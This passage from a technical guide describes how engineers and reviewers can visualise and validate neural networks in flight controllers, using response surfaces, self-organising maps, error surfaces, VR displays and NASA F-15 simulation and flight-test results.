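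For the F-15, Mackall and colleagues give a specification that divides the pre-trained network into sub-networks with three to five inputs each. A three-input network has three possible pairs of inputs to plot, while a five-input network has ten. Each plot of a five-input network also leaves three inputs to fix, so engineers can draw only a selection. Angle of attack and speed are one sensible pair, because the specification calls for varying both to study sensor errors. Around two flight conditions, engineers vary the angle of attack by up to 2 degrees either way in steps of 0.25, and the speed by up to Mach 0.04 either way in steps of 0.005. Each range has 17 values, so combining them would give a surface of 289 points at the scale on which sensor errors matter.

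Some features of a surface come from the software around the network. Suppose an engineer plots a coefficient against speed and altitude, with the angle of attack at 18 degrees. The F-15 software capped the angle of attack at 20 degrees if the speed was at most Mach 0.85 or the altitude was at least 25,000 feet, and at 14 degrees otherwise. In the fast, low corner of the plot, the network receives 14 degrees, and elsewhere it receives 18. The surface will probably have a step along both edges of that corner, even if the network is smooth. Bypassing the cap would remove the step, but the network might then operate outside its training data. The step still matters for validation, because an aircraft that accelerates through Mach 0.85 at 20,000 feet and 18 degrees will cross it.

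The same software removed the sign of the sideslip angle before passing it to the network. A surface drawn from −10 to 10 degrees is therefore symmetrical about zero, often with a crease down the middle.

An engineer can draw the whole input space of a sub-network with three inputs as a box. One of the F-15's sub-networks, for example, takes only speed, angle of attack and sideslip. VizWiz let engineers draw an isosurface, the set of points inside the box where the output equals a chosen value. If that value is a permitted limit, the isosurface separates the points where the output is within the limit from those where it is outside it. Engineers could also slide a flat cutting plane through the box and see the output on it in colour.

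### Maps that organise themselves

The early versions of NASA's adaptive flight controller used an online-learning network called a dynamic cell structure. Its nodes have positions in the space of possible inputs, so an engineer can plot them at those positions. The network is a variant of the self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the early 1980s to visualise data with many dimensions.

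A self-organising map is a sheet of nodes, linked to their neighbours like the knots in a fishing net. It trains much like the F-15's online-learning network. For each data point, the nearest node and its neighbours on the sheet move a little towards that point. At first the neighbourhood is large, so the whole sheet spreads out over the data. Later the neighbourhood and the moves shrink, and the nodes settle into place individually. The usual measure of quality is the average quantisation error, the average distance from a data point to its nearest node.

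A dynamic cell structure adds nodes and changes the links between them as it learns, instead of using a fixed sheet. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2006), the program that NASA used to learn an aircraft's characteristics from wind-tunnel data starts with two nodes and adds more, one at a time, where they will reduce the total error most. In the standard method, each input strengthens the link between the two nodes nearest to it and weakens the nearest node's other links, and the program deletes links that become too weak.

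With two inputs and one output, an engineer can plot each node at its two input values, with its output as the height, and draw the links as lines. Drawings at 2, 10 and 50 nodes, on the same axes, would show how the network grew. A reviewer could check whether the nodes cover the operating envelope and whether any long links stretch across areas with no data. The reviewer should also investigate nodes that keep piling up in one place. They may be following a real transition, such as the one near the speed of sound, or the data may contain contradictory outputs for the same input, which adding nodes cannot fix. NASA Tech Briefs describes the error as becoming evenly spread over the nodes during learning. If the engineer colours each node by its accumulated error, a node that stands out suggests that the error has not spread evenly.

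The links matter because the program uses neighbouring nodes to estimate new values. Suppose four nodes are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. Linking them in the order 1–2–3–4 is correct, while 1–3–2–4 would make the program use the wrong neighbours for some estimates. The average quantisation error is the same in both cases because it depends only on the nodes' positions, but a drawing shows the second chain doubling back on itself.

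Mackall and colleagues describe a simpler rule, in which the network outputs the value of the nearest node, and they stress testing points near the boundaries between nodes' regions, where the output changes abruptly. In the F-15 sample data, if two nodes are at sideslip angles of 5 and 7.5 degrees, with outputs of 0.00093 and −0.001758, the output jumps from one value to the other at 6.25 degrees. The response surface of such a network is a series of flat steps. Blending the values of linked nodes should smooth these out, so steps in the plot would be a reason to check which rule the software uses.

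With more than three inputs, an ordinary plot cannot give each input its own axis. If altitude is left out, two nodes at very different altitudes may land on the same spot. *SOM-based data visualization methods* (Vesanto, 1999) describes ways around this problem for self-organising maps. Most of them also work when another method chooses the representative points and a projection then arranges them, so they should be useful for dynamic cell structures too.

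The standard display is the unified distance matrix, or U-matrix. It keeps the map's regular grid and colours the space between adjacent nodes by the distance between their positions in the data. *U-matrix* describes a version in which dark colours mark large distances and light areas mark clusters. Suppose five nodes in a row represent speeds of Mach 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2. The distances between neighbours are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so a dark band separates the third node from the fourth. A reviewer would see from the band that the training data may contain almost nothing around the speed of sound.

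Engineers must scale the inputs before measuring distances. If the nodes also record altitude in feet, a difference of 1,000 feet far outweighs a difference of Mach 0.6, and the gap disappears from the picture. Even with good scaling, clusters can be hard to see in large problems, as Hamel and Brown (2011) point out in *Improved Interpretability of the Unified Distance Matrix with Connected Components*. Their solution is to treat the map as a network of connected nodes and mark each connected group as a cluster.

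Component planes are simpler than the U-matrix and complement it. Each plane is a copy of the map coloured by the value of one input. *Component plane representation* explains that two similar planes indicate a strong correlation between their inputs. If the planes for speed and altitude match, the aircraft in the training data probably flew fast only when it was high. A reviewer should ask how the network behaves when the aircraft is fast and low.

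These maps are flat, but engineers can plot the distances as heights, so that mountain ranges separate the clusters. Vesanto's *SOM_DEMO3* (2000), a demonstration for a Matlab toolbox, includes a function that places the nodes at any coordinates the user chooses. Vesanto's earlier diploma project, "Self-Organizing Map in Virtual Light", computed the map in Matlab and displayed it in VRML, a format for three-dimensional scenes in web browsers. *Techniques for Effective/Efficient Visualizations Over the Internet* notes that the project worked on low-end displays, so a reviewer could have explored the map without a graphics workstation. Current browsers can't open VRML files without extra software, so anyone who archived such a scene as evidence would also need to have kept a viewer.

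*Visual Exploration of Self-Organizing Maps* describes software that slowly turns the data through many projections while the map trains, so two distant nodes are less likely to look like neighbours in every view. The user can also explore how the nodes in these projections correspond to those on the flat map.

### Error surfaces

An error surface has the same form as a response surface, but its horizontal axes show changes to the weights, and its height shows the network's error on a set of examples. Researchers use these plots to study training, and a reviewer might see one used to support a claim that training reached a good solution.

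A network with a million weights has a million possible axes, so the engineer has to choose two directions. Call the trained weights θ and the directions δ and η. The plot shows

height(p, q) = error(θ + pδ + qη)

where p and q usually run from −1 to 1. The centre of the plot is the trained network. Each point requires a run through all the examples, so a 51 × 51 grid takes 2,601 runs.

Engineers often choose the directions at random, but raw random directions make the shape depend on an irrelevant matter of scale. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, whose output is

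y = w2 × max(0, w1 × x)

With x = 1, a network with weights w1 = 1 and w2 = 1 outputs 1, and so does one with w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1. The two networks behave identically for every input. Adding 0.1 to both weights changes the first network's output to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the second's to 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02. If the correct output is 1, the squared error is 0.04 for the first network and 1.04 for the second, so the second appears to sit in a far steeper valley.

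Li and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, proposed a normalisation that removes this effect. They divide each random direction into groups, one for each filter in a convolutional layer or each unit in an ordinary layer, and rescale each group to the length of the corresponding weights:

new direction = direction × (length of weights / length of direction)

In the example, a 10% step now changes w1 = 10 to 11 and w2 = 0.1 to 0.11. The output becomes 1.21, as it does for the first network. With this method, Li and colleagues found that very deep networks had much smoother error surfaces if they included shortcut connections, which let values skip layers.

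Normalisation does not make the choice of directions harmless. The faulty nine-number network has an error of about 0.5, and its second hidden unit has the weights −20 and −20 and the bias 10. As a group, these three numbers have a length of √(400 + 400 + 100) = 30. Consider two directions that change only this unit, both also of length 30:

- The direction (0, 0, 30) changes only the bias. The error stays near 0.5 at first, drops sharply when the bias reaches 20, and is almost 0 from a bias of 22 to one of 38. The plot shows a plateau, a cliff and a valley floor.
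- The direction (−20, −20, 10) strengthens or weakens the whole unit without moving the line at which it switches. From p = −0.8 to p = 1, the error hardly moves from 0.5. The plot shows an almost endless plateau.

Both pictures are correct, but only one shows that a working network is nearby. An engineer can try changing each number in turn when a network has nine, but when it has a million, most random directions will mix the important change with many unimportant ones.

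The mixing can also hide a direction in which the surface curves downwards. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of the curvatures along the surface's main axes. If 999 of these are +1 and one is −100, the average is about +0.9, and most random slices will look like the bottom of a bowl. If a slice does curve downwards, the full surface must too, but a slice that curves only upwards is only weak evidence that the surface has no downward curve.

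Mackall and colleagues recommend using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the error, to distinguish a true minimum from a flat spot where training has stalled. If the slope is zero and all the main curvatures are positive, the network is at a minimum, though perhaps only a local one. A reviewer who receives an error surface should ask for those curvatures and for the error at the centre, because a network whose error surface is a perfectly round bowl has still failed if its lowest error is 0.5.

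### Models to walk around in

Engineers can also build a three-dimensional model of the network itself. WPI reports little benefit from an early VRML model, which placed the inputs at the front, the hidden units in the middle and the outputs at the back. The positions of units in an ordinary network are arbitrary, and flying through the model revealed nothing that the first view had not shown. The model also did not show the sizes of the weights.

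The objection does not apply when positions have a meaning. In *Visualization Techniques for Neuroscience-Inspired Dynamic Architectures*, Drouhard (2015) drew networks whose units have real coordinates in space. The distance between two units determines how long a signal takes to travel between them. A signal takes 12 time units to travel between units at (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 12), but a flat drawing that ignores the third coordinate puts both in the same place. The tool can also draw inactive parts faintly, so that a few active units remain visible in a dense network, and can replace a whole sub-network with a single placeholder.

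Virtual reality puts the viewer inside the model. Several developers have designed VR tools for people like the reviewer. *Deep Learning Development Environment in Virtual Reality* (2019) presents a tool for professionals whose main field is not machine learning, which lets them build a network from a sequence of layers. Oberhauser's *VR-ANN* aims to make even large models accessible to novices and infrequent users. Developers have been slower to show that headsets help. *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality* (2023) summarises one study whose developers still proposed a comparison with an ordinary desktop display as future work.

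Magana, Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues (2025) have since made that comparison. They taught 56 students about a network that recognises handwritten digits. Twenty-nine wore a headset that placed the network's layers around their real desk, and 27 used a flat version of the same lesson on a laptop. Both groups could draw digits and see how the network responded. During the lesson they answered six multiple-choice questions, such as what the weights represent and which of four test digits the network was least confident about.

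| | Headset | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Range of scores | 1 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Time in lesson | 724 seconds | 579 seconds |
| Usability out of 100 | 60.1 | 57.9 |
| Overall satisfaction out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Likelihood of recommending, out of 10 | 7.9 | 6.5 |

The headset group enjoyed the lesson more and spent 25% longer on it, but did not learn more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 0.7 of a question worse with the headset to 0.3 better, so a large benefit on this test is unlikely. About half of the headset group had never used such a device, which may have held them back, while the laptop's small screen may have held back the other group. None of the test questions involved finding a fault.

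*Spatial Exploration Behavior in XR Learning*, by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, separately analyses the same participants' movements. On average, headset users moved their pointer 132.5 metres and turned their heads through the equivalent of 27 full circles, while laptop users moved their cursor 9.5 metres. Gu and colleagues caution that so much movement could mean either careful exploration or a confused search, and that engaging visualisations can create illusions of understanding. The layout requires some of the movement because it spans about 240 degrees, so a user cannot see the first and last layers together and has to remember one while looking at the other.

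Three-dimensional models on an ordinary screen have not shown a clear advantage either. In Sharma and Rawassizadeh's study, students who tried seven tools gave LLM Visualization, a three-dimensional walkthrough of a small language model, a usability score of 67.18 out of 100. They gave Transformer Explainer, a flat tool for the same kind of model, 66.85. The tools' scores for mental workload (2.11 and 2.15 out of 5) and trust (3.85 and 3.89) were also close. The survey *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025), which covers networks of all kinds, reports mostly positive effects for stereoscopic screens. It also describes a game about finding shortest paths in which augmented reality was more engaging but less effective for understanding.

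A reviewer therefore has little reason to ask for a headset to view an ordinary layered network. A headset is easier to justify for a network like Drouhard's, because a two-dimensional picture of it would lose information.

### Seeing behind the ridge

In every three-dimensional picture on a screen, near things hide far ones. Viewed from the corner (0, 0), the ridge in the sound nine-number network hides the low ground at (1, 1). If all three axes have the same scale, the reviewer has to look down at more than 70 degrees to see that corner over the ridge. From 30 degrees, a common default, an unwanted bump 0.7 high at (1, 1) would be hidden.

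Rotating the plot reveals parts of the surface hidden behind ridges. It also makes depth easier to judge, because near parts of the surface move differently from far ones. Readers can't rotate a plot in a printed report, so engineers should save views from all four corners, or at least from opposite sides of any ridge.

Perspective distorts heights, since a peak twice as far from the viewer appears half as tall. Most plotting software can switch to a parallel projection, which draws equal heights at equal size at any distance. Even then, values are difficult to read, because the height of a point on the screen depends on how far away that part of the surface is, and there is no axis beside the point to read the height from.

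A linked slice solves this by showing an ordinary curve next to the surface. The reviewer drags a line across the surface, and the curve shows the output along it. For the sound network at b = 0, the output is low until a reaches about 0.5 and then stays high. At b = 1 it does the opposite. The reviewer can read both curves against a normal vertical axis and add a line for the permitted limit.

Contour lines show the whole surface from directly above, so no part of it blocks the view of another. Each line joins points with the same output. In the sound network, the lines for 0.1 and 0.9 on the lower side of the ridge are at a + b = 0.478 and a + b = 0.522. They almost merge because the surface is so steep there. The faulty network has no contour lines at all. A reviewer could mistake its blank map for a plotting error, so the map should state the highest and lowest outputs. With lines only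 at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a bump that rises from 0 to 0.2 would not appear, so the engineer should include a line at the limit in the specification.

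## Watching the network act in a simulation

In a simulation, the reviewer watches the aircraft or car that the network helps to control, rather than a picture of the network such as a Hinton diagram or a response surface. A flight-control engineer may not know whether a ridge in a response surface is a problem, but will see at once that something is wrong if the pilot pulls the nose up and the aircraft also rolls to the right. Simulation is especially useful for online-learning networks, because the reviewer can watch the weights change and see how the changes affect the flight.

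Engineers on NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project for the F-15 tested similar controllers on desktop computers, in simulators with pilots, and in the air, so their results are evidence of how far a reviewer can trust such a simulation.

### The control loop

The project's F-15 had canards, which are small movable surfaces in front of the wings. Its flight computers could imitate damage by freezing a control surface or by changing how the canards responded. After evaluating the dynamic cell structure network in flights that Phelan reported, NASA flew a second-generation controller in 2006. This controller also learned in flight, and it needed no information about what had failed. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe its design and the flights. The controller repeats five steps:

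1. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into the roll, pitch and yaw rates that a well-behaved aircraft would have.
2. The controller compares these rates with the measured ones. The difference is the tracking error.
3. Conventional feedback works out a correction from the error, its running total and its rate of change.
4. The network supplies a further correction.
5. A simplified model of the aircraft, run backwards, converts the resulting acceleration into movements of the control surfaces.

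For each axis, the acceleration that goes into the last step is

command = reference acceleration + feedback correction − network correction

Suppose one of the stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail, gets stuck and rolls the aircraft with an acceleration of 4 degrees per second squared while the pilot wants to fly level. Once the network's correction reaches 4, the command is −4 and the unwanted acceleration stops. But the running total in the feedback could also reach −4 without the network. Bomben and colleagues met this problem in flight. The conventional feedback coped reasonably well with the simulated failures, so they had difficulty determining how much the network had contributed. A reviewer therefore needs to see each run with the network on and with it off.

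NASA flew a sigma-pi network, which multiplies functions of its inputs together to produce a list of values, then adds these up with a weight on each. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rule by which each weight W changes:

rate of change of W = −G × (Z × b + L × |Z| × W)

Here b is the value the weight multiplies, Z is a learning signal calculated from the tracking error, G sets the learning speed, and L limits weight growth. If b stays at 1, L is 0.1 and the error never changes sign, the weight approaches a size of 10, where the two terms in the bracket cancel. Without L, the weight would keep growing as long as any error remained. The developers also made the network ignore very small errors so it would not adapt constantly.

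### A simulator on a desktop computer

West Virginia University built a simulator of this aircraft in Simulink, a program for assembling models from connected blocks. According to *Post-Failure Analisys of an Adaptive Predictor-Corrector Neural Controller on a Flight Simulator*, by Battipede, Gili and colleagues, the simulator looks up aerodynamic and engine characteristics in 42 tables, based on speed, altitude, airflow angles and control surface positions. A second program, the Aviator Visual Design Simulator, provides the graphic display. The user can fly with a joystick or play back recorded commands, and can jam a control surface or destroy part of it.

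A later version added menus for choosing the failure and coloured flags for abnormal conditions. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) report in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* that the user can also plot the tracking errors and surface positions together with the network's output, the sum of its weights and their rate of change.

A sum of weights is a crude measure, since weights of 3 and −1 have the same sum as weights of 30 and −28, but it can still be useful. In one simulated failure, the network's output revealed the abnormal condition and the sum of the weights did not. In another, the reverse happened. The team found that none of the 36 signals it had considered was redundant, but kept only six in the automatic safety monitor to make it easier to validate, whereas a reviewer's display can include more.

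Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues, in *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15*, used the university's simulator to compare three types of network:

- EMRAN, which adds a unit when the error is large, has been large recently, and the input is far from every existing unit. At each step it updates only the most active units.
- A conventional network with a single hidden layer.
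- A sigma-pi network.

They ran six tests at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. In five of them, a surface jammed after 40 seconds. Some tests had no pilot input, and others used doublets, in which the pilot moves a control one way and then the other. The table gives the standard deviation of the tracking error, in degrees per second, for some of the results.

| Failure and axis | No network | EMRAN | Single hidden layer | Sigma-pi |
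|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right stabilator at −4°, no pilot input: roll | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| Same run: pitch | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Right stabilator at +8°, no pilot input: roll | unstable | 1.30 | 1.55 | unstable |
| Left canard at −4°, doublets: yaw | 1.76 | 2.56 | 1.01 | 1.82 |

Perhinschi and colleagues concluded that all three networks were promising and that EMRAN was slightly ahead. However, some results for single axes were poor. EMRAN's yaw error in the canard test was 46% larger than with no network, and the sigma-pi network made the roll error worse in the milder stabilator test and failed to stabilise the aircraft in the severe one. NASA nevertheless flew the sigma-pi type in 2006. The published sigma-pi figures also need checking, because on all three axes they are identical to four decimal places for a test with a jammed stabilator and a test with no failure,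 which is probably a copying mistake.

The standard deviation also doesn't measure steady drift. In the severe stabilator test, EMRAN kept the aircraft stable, but the pitch rate was wrong by 0.91 degrees per second on average, which adds up to about 55 degrees over a minute. A reviewer watching the simulated aircraft would see its nose drift away from where it should be.

Pilots also noticed problems that the chosen measures did not show. The project's early objectives emphasised reducing the initial jolt after a failure and following the reference model. In late 2003, a pilot in NASA's simulator reported persistent cross-coupling after a stabilator failure, meaning that a command on one axis also moved the aircraft on another. Napolitano and colleagues responded by adding a penalty for cross-coupling to the error that the network is trained to reduce, and their simulations then showed less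 of it. According to Bomben and colleagues, piloted simulation showed that reducing cross-coupling was the more important objective. This is validation in the strict sense because the pilot, without inspecting the network's weights, found a fault in the developers' objectives.

A desktop simulation can hide timing problems because it can pause simulated time until the network finishes its calculation. The most accurate of the four network designs that Battipede and colleagues tested took up to four times as long to simulate as the simplest. In flight, the network has to run in real time, so engineers also have to measure its speed on the flight computer.

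### A band around the network's output

*A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (Gupta and Schumann, 2004) plots the network's correction against time and adds a band around the line to show how far to trust the correction. The true value should lie within the band with a probability of 95%.

The tool uses a Bayesian method to estimate the uncertainty of the output from the network's training history and current weights. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the output.

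The calculation is short for a network that adds up weighted values, as a sigma-pi network does. If the uncertainties in the weights are independent, then

variance of output = sum of (b² × variance of W)

If two values are 1 and 2, and their weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05, the variance is 1 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The standard deviation is therefore 0.14, and the band extends 0.28 to either side. If a sharp manoeuvre doubles the second value to 4, the variance rises to 0.05 and the band extends 0.45 to either side, although the weights have not changed. A wider band can therefore mean that the network is still learning or that its inputs have become more extreme.

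Gupta and Schumann plotted three simulated runs of the F-15, with something happening 1.5 seconds into each:

- In the first run, the aircraft was healthy and the pilot gave a command. The network made a small correction for inaccuracies in the controller's model of the aircraft. The band widened while the network adapted, then narrowed again.
- In the second, a control surface stuck. The network's correction was much larger and so was the band.
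- In the third, the surface stuck at a different angle. The correction swung up and down in large waves and the band was very wide. This aircraft was already close to the limit of stability.

A reviewer who knows nothing about Bayesian statistics can tell these pictures apart, and they would make good reference examples. In the third picture, the waves may be a more important warning than the width, because they show the correction repeatedly overshooting. Width alone is harder to interpret, because it also increased in the healthy run.

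Gupta, Guenther and colleagues used the tool in a longer run on NASA's Dryden simulator, which has a cockpit and a projected view. The band was narrow at first and widened sharply after a canard failure. As the pilot gave further commands, the network kept adapting, but the band stayed much narrower. They interpret this as successful learning.

That interpretation needs to be checked against the tracking error, plotted on the same time axis, which would show whether the aircraft is doing what the pilot asked. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the tool cannot distinguish a local minimum from the best solution, so a network may settle on a poor correction and still have a narrow band around it. Gupta and Schumann do not report how often the true value fell inside the band, so the 95% figure depends on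 the statistical assumptions.

### A fault that nobody had planted

In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) looked for faults in a Simulink model of the controller that researchers had used in 2001. They did not seed the model with errors. Because they had no requirements document, they wrote their own definition of failure, which included impossible jumps in height, excessive rates of rotation, and any output that became infinite or "not a number", the code a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result.

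They varied eight settings of the conventional controller and three learning rates in the network, dividing the range of each into five parts. Trying every combination would take 5¹¹ runs, or about 49 million, so they chose 487 runs that together covered every combination of any three of the eleven parameters. Each run simulated ten seconds of flight, with doublets on all three axes at once.

Slightly over half of the runs failed, producing outputs that were not numbers. A program that searches for patterns in such results linked the failures to one setting in the roll controller. More than 90% of the runs failed when this setting was between 0.54 and 0.60, but some runs failed at other values too, so the setting alone did not explain the failures. When the researchers removed the networks and repeated the runs, no output became invalid.

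This pointed to the network for the roll axis. The researchers recorded its inputs and outputs and found a moment when valid inputs produced an invalid output. They then gave those inputs to a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a piece of code. The model checker had run out of memory on the whole system but could handle this one network. It traced the fault to an exponential function with no limit on its input. Adding a limit removed the failures.

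The published description of the sigma-pi network suggests how this could happen, because it includes terms of the form

(1 − exp(x)) / (1 + exp(x))

For large x, the correct answer is almost exactly −1. But in standard double-precision arithmetic, exp(710) is too large to store, so the computer treats it as infinite. It then divides minus infinity by infinity, which has no valid result. Calculations that use this result are also invalid, so the error spreads through the controller.

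Thompson and colleagues note that such a fault could have been fatal in an aircraft, although this model was only a research tool. The simulation could show that something was wrong and roughly where, but finding the cause took a separate analysis of the code. Reviewers should also know what an invalid value looks like on their display. Many plotting programs omit invalid values, so the only sign of one may be a line that stops early.

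### From the simulator to the air

Jacklin and colleagues rank simulators by fidelity, or how closely they reproduce the real system. The simplest simulators run a linear model on a desktop computer. More realistic ones add the aircraft's nonlinear behaviour, then a cockpit, the actual flight computers, and finally a moving platform or a real aircraft on the ground. Jacklin and colleagues recommend using the cheapest level as much as possible and checking its results against the next level up.

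The largest change may come when a person takes the controls. Sagoo (2008), in *Pilot in Loop Assessment of Fault Tolerant Flight Control Schemes*, connected West Virginia's F-15 model to a moving simulator and tested a program that identifies failures from correlations between the roll, pitch and yaw rates. The program performed well on a desktop computer with no pilot, but made more mistakes with one because the pilot's corrections also created correlations between the rates. After some tuning, it correctly identified 87 of 90 sensor failures.

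A pilot can also make a system look better. Larson and colleagues found that scripted stick movements sometimes caused the safety monitor to switch the network off almost immediately. When they replayed movements recorded from a human pilot, they could complete the runs, because the pilot had compensated for the damage to the aircraft.

In the 2006 flights, two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and then tracked it through a turn at three times the force of gravity. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control. Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, and 4 to 6 acceptable. They used a separate scale for pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. On that scale, 1 means no tendency towards it. The table shows how some of the ratings in the tracking task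 changed when NASA switched the network on.

| Failure and pilot | Bringing the sight onto the target | Holding it there | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard feedback at −0.5 of normal, pilot A | 4 to 3 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Left stabilator frozen at its normal position, pilot A | 5 to 3 | 4 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Same failure, pilot B, pitch | 4 to 3 | 4 to between 3 and 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Left stabilator frozen 2° from normal, pilot B, pitch | 2 to 5 | 2.5 to 6 | 2 to 4 |

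The network helped pilot A with the canard failure, but pilot B found it made sideways control worse. With the stabilator failures, it often made oscillation more likely. Bomben and colleagues conclude that this happened mainly in pitch, while Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report better pitch response but a tendency to oscillate in roll. The ratings include both problems, as pilot B had pitch oscillations in the tracking task and sideways ones when flying in formation.

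Two ratings per failure are little evidence, and the pilots were learning as well as the network. Without the network, pilot A rated the frozen stabilator 6 and 5 in formation flight one day, then 3 and 3 on a later flight. That change is as large as most of the differences in the table. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the severe failures and have not grown used to the milder ones. The same precaution would make sense for reviewers in a simulator.

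NASA also used the flights to check the simulator. Bomben and colleagues compared three properties of the aircraft's motion with the stabilator frozen and the network off. The "short period" in the table is the quick nodding that follows a pull on the stick, and damping measures how fast it dies away.

| Property | Flight | Simulator with pilots | Simulator with automatic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
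| Short-period frequency (radians per second) | 2.11 | 1.96 and 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Short-period damping | 0.43 | 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Time constant of roll (seconds) | 0.26 | 0.25 and 0.24 | 0.27 |

The frequency and roll values agree well, but the damping values differ. In a simple oscillating system, a sudden command produces an overshoot of about 4% with damping of 0.72 and about 22% with damping of 0.43. A reviewer who watched only the automatic runs would have expected a much steadier aircraft. The flight measurements were noisier than the simulated ones, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller or larger.

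The simulator also correctly predicted that the stabilator failure would make oscillation likely, and the weights changed in flight much as expected. But the simulator overestimated the effect of the canard failure. Without the network, the aircraft flew better than predicted, which left less for the network to improve. Although this error was on the side of caution, it matters for validation because it made the network look more valuable than it turned out to be.

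### Setting up the runs

A reviewer should choose the scenarios before seeing any results, starting with the specification, the hazard analysis and the edges of the operating envelope. The scenarios should include healthy flight, because a network that helps a damaged aircraft may disturb a healthy one. They should also include failures in both directions. When Gupta, Guenther and colleagues varied the canard response from −0.5 to 2 times a reference value, the network clearly reduced the initial swing at the negative end but made almost no difference at the positive end. A reviewer who tested only −0.5 would have overestimated the network's benefit.

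The next step is to inject failures, including failures of the network itself. Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover, in which the network suddenly commands a large, sustained movement. Their first safety monitor switched the network off when the aircraft reached 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft on to about 10.5 g. Someone reading the monitor's specification would expect a maximum of 6 g, and only the simulated motion revealed the overshoot. A redesigned monitor, which restricted large changes that persisted in one direction, kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

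The timing of a failure also matters, because a failure that is dangerous in level flight may be harmless halfway through a turn, or vice versa. Larson and colleagues repeated each manoeuvre with the hardover starting half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs.

During each run, the display should put the pilot's commands, the aircraft's motion, the surface positions and the network's signals on one time axis. In a test with no failure, Larson and colleagues recorded good handling throughout, but four of the weights for the yaw axis kept growing until the end. These weights were still small, and switching the network off caused only a slight jolt. A reviewer would have missed the growth by watching only the aircraft, but after seeing it in the weights could reasonably ask for a longer run to check whether it stops.

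Network signals can also help explain the aircraft's motion, and vice versa. On one flight with a frozen stabilator, pilot A noticed that the aircraft became easier to fly after about 30 seconds, and the recorded weights changed significantly at about the same time. The oscillation rating improved from 4 to 3, but it had also been 3 with the network off. The plot therefore supports the claim that the network adapted, but not that the pilot was better off with it.

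As with clipped outputs, the reviewer should also see the network's commands from before the safety monitor limits them.

To repeat a run exactly, engineers should log the software version, settings, starting weights, random seeds, pilot inputs, and the time and type of each failure. A repeat on different hardware may still differ slightly. Larson and colleagues ran the same test case in Simulink, then as generated code, then on the flight hardware, where a data link reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits, so they agreed on a tolerance instead of requiring identical results.

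Replay can also test the simulator. On a later version of the controller, Larson and colleagues recorded the pilot's stick, pedal and throttle movements during a flight in which the left stabilator froze after 7.5 seconds. They fed these into the simulator and plotted its results together with those from the flight. The aircraft's angles and rates matched very well, and so did the network's signals, except for a yaw signal that was very small anyway.

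Such a match is good evidence about the aircraft model and the network, but only for that flight. The replay also fixes the pilot's actions. Pilot-induced oscillation arises because the pilot reacts to the aircraft, so a replay cannot show whether a pilot in the simulator would have started to oscillate too. Testing that requires a new run with a person at the controls.

For a network that takes camera images, a replay would have to recreate the scene as well as the motion. Engineers could run the network on both the original video and the simulated version, then compare the outputs frame by frame. Simulated images that look realistic to a person may still differ from the original video in ways that affect the network.

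### Missed scenarios and simulator errors

Even a modest set of scenarios can take too long to simulate. Suppose the reviewer wants to jam each of eight control surfaces at nine angles and 20 starting times, for ten speeds and ten altitudes. That makes 144,000 runs, which at 20 seconds each would take 33 days in real time. Simulating jams of two surfaces at once would take almost three years. Jacklin and colleagues describe a program called RASCLE that saves time by changing the conditions in whichever direction makes the aircraft less stable. This is a good way to find trouble, but it may miss a dangerous region if a safe one lies between it and the search's starting point.

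Random runs let a reviewer estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who sees 300 clean runs can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but cannot claim that it is below one in a million. That limit applies only to the kinds of scenario the engineers sampled, as the simulator reproduces them.

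Running more simulations does not correct an error in the simulator. Bomben and colleagues warn that the standards for aircraft models do not cover how surfaces that normally control pitch also affect roll and yaw. This effect is minor when the surfaces on both sides of the aircraft move together, but central when one stabilator is stuck. The model is therefore likely to be least accurate in the situations NASA designed the network to handle.

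Changes elsewhere in the system can also make old results obsolete. In the project's first simulations, the conventional controller responded so strongly that it handled most failures with little help from the network. Engineers then found that it could cause dangerous vibrations in the aircraft's structure. They had to weaken the controller, which left the aircraft less able to cope with failures and the network with much more to do. The earlier runs had tested the network in an easier job than it would have in flight, so the engineers needed to repeat them even if nobody had changed the network.

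## Choosing between two dimensions, three dimensions and simulation

A reviewer rarely has time to look at a network in every way, so it usually makes sense to use the view that takes the least effort and is still enough to answer the reviewer's question. The table compares the options for a network in a flight controller.

| | Flat drawing | Three-dimensional plot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
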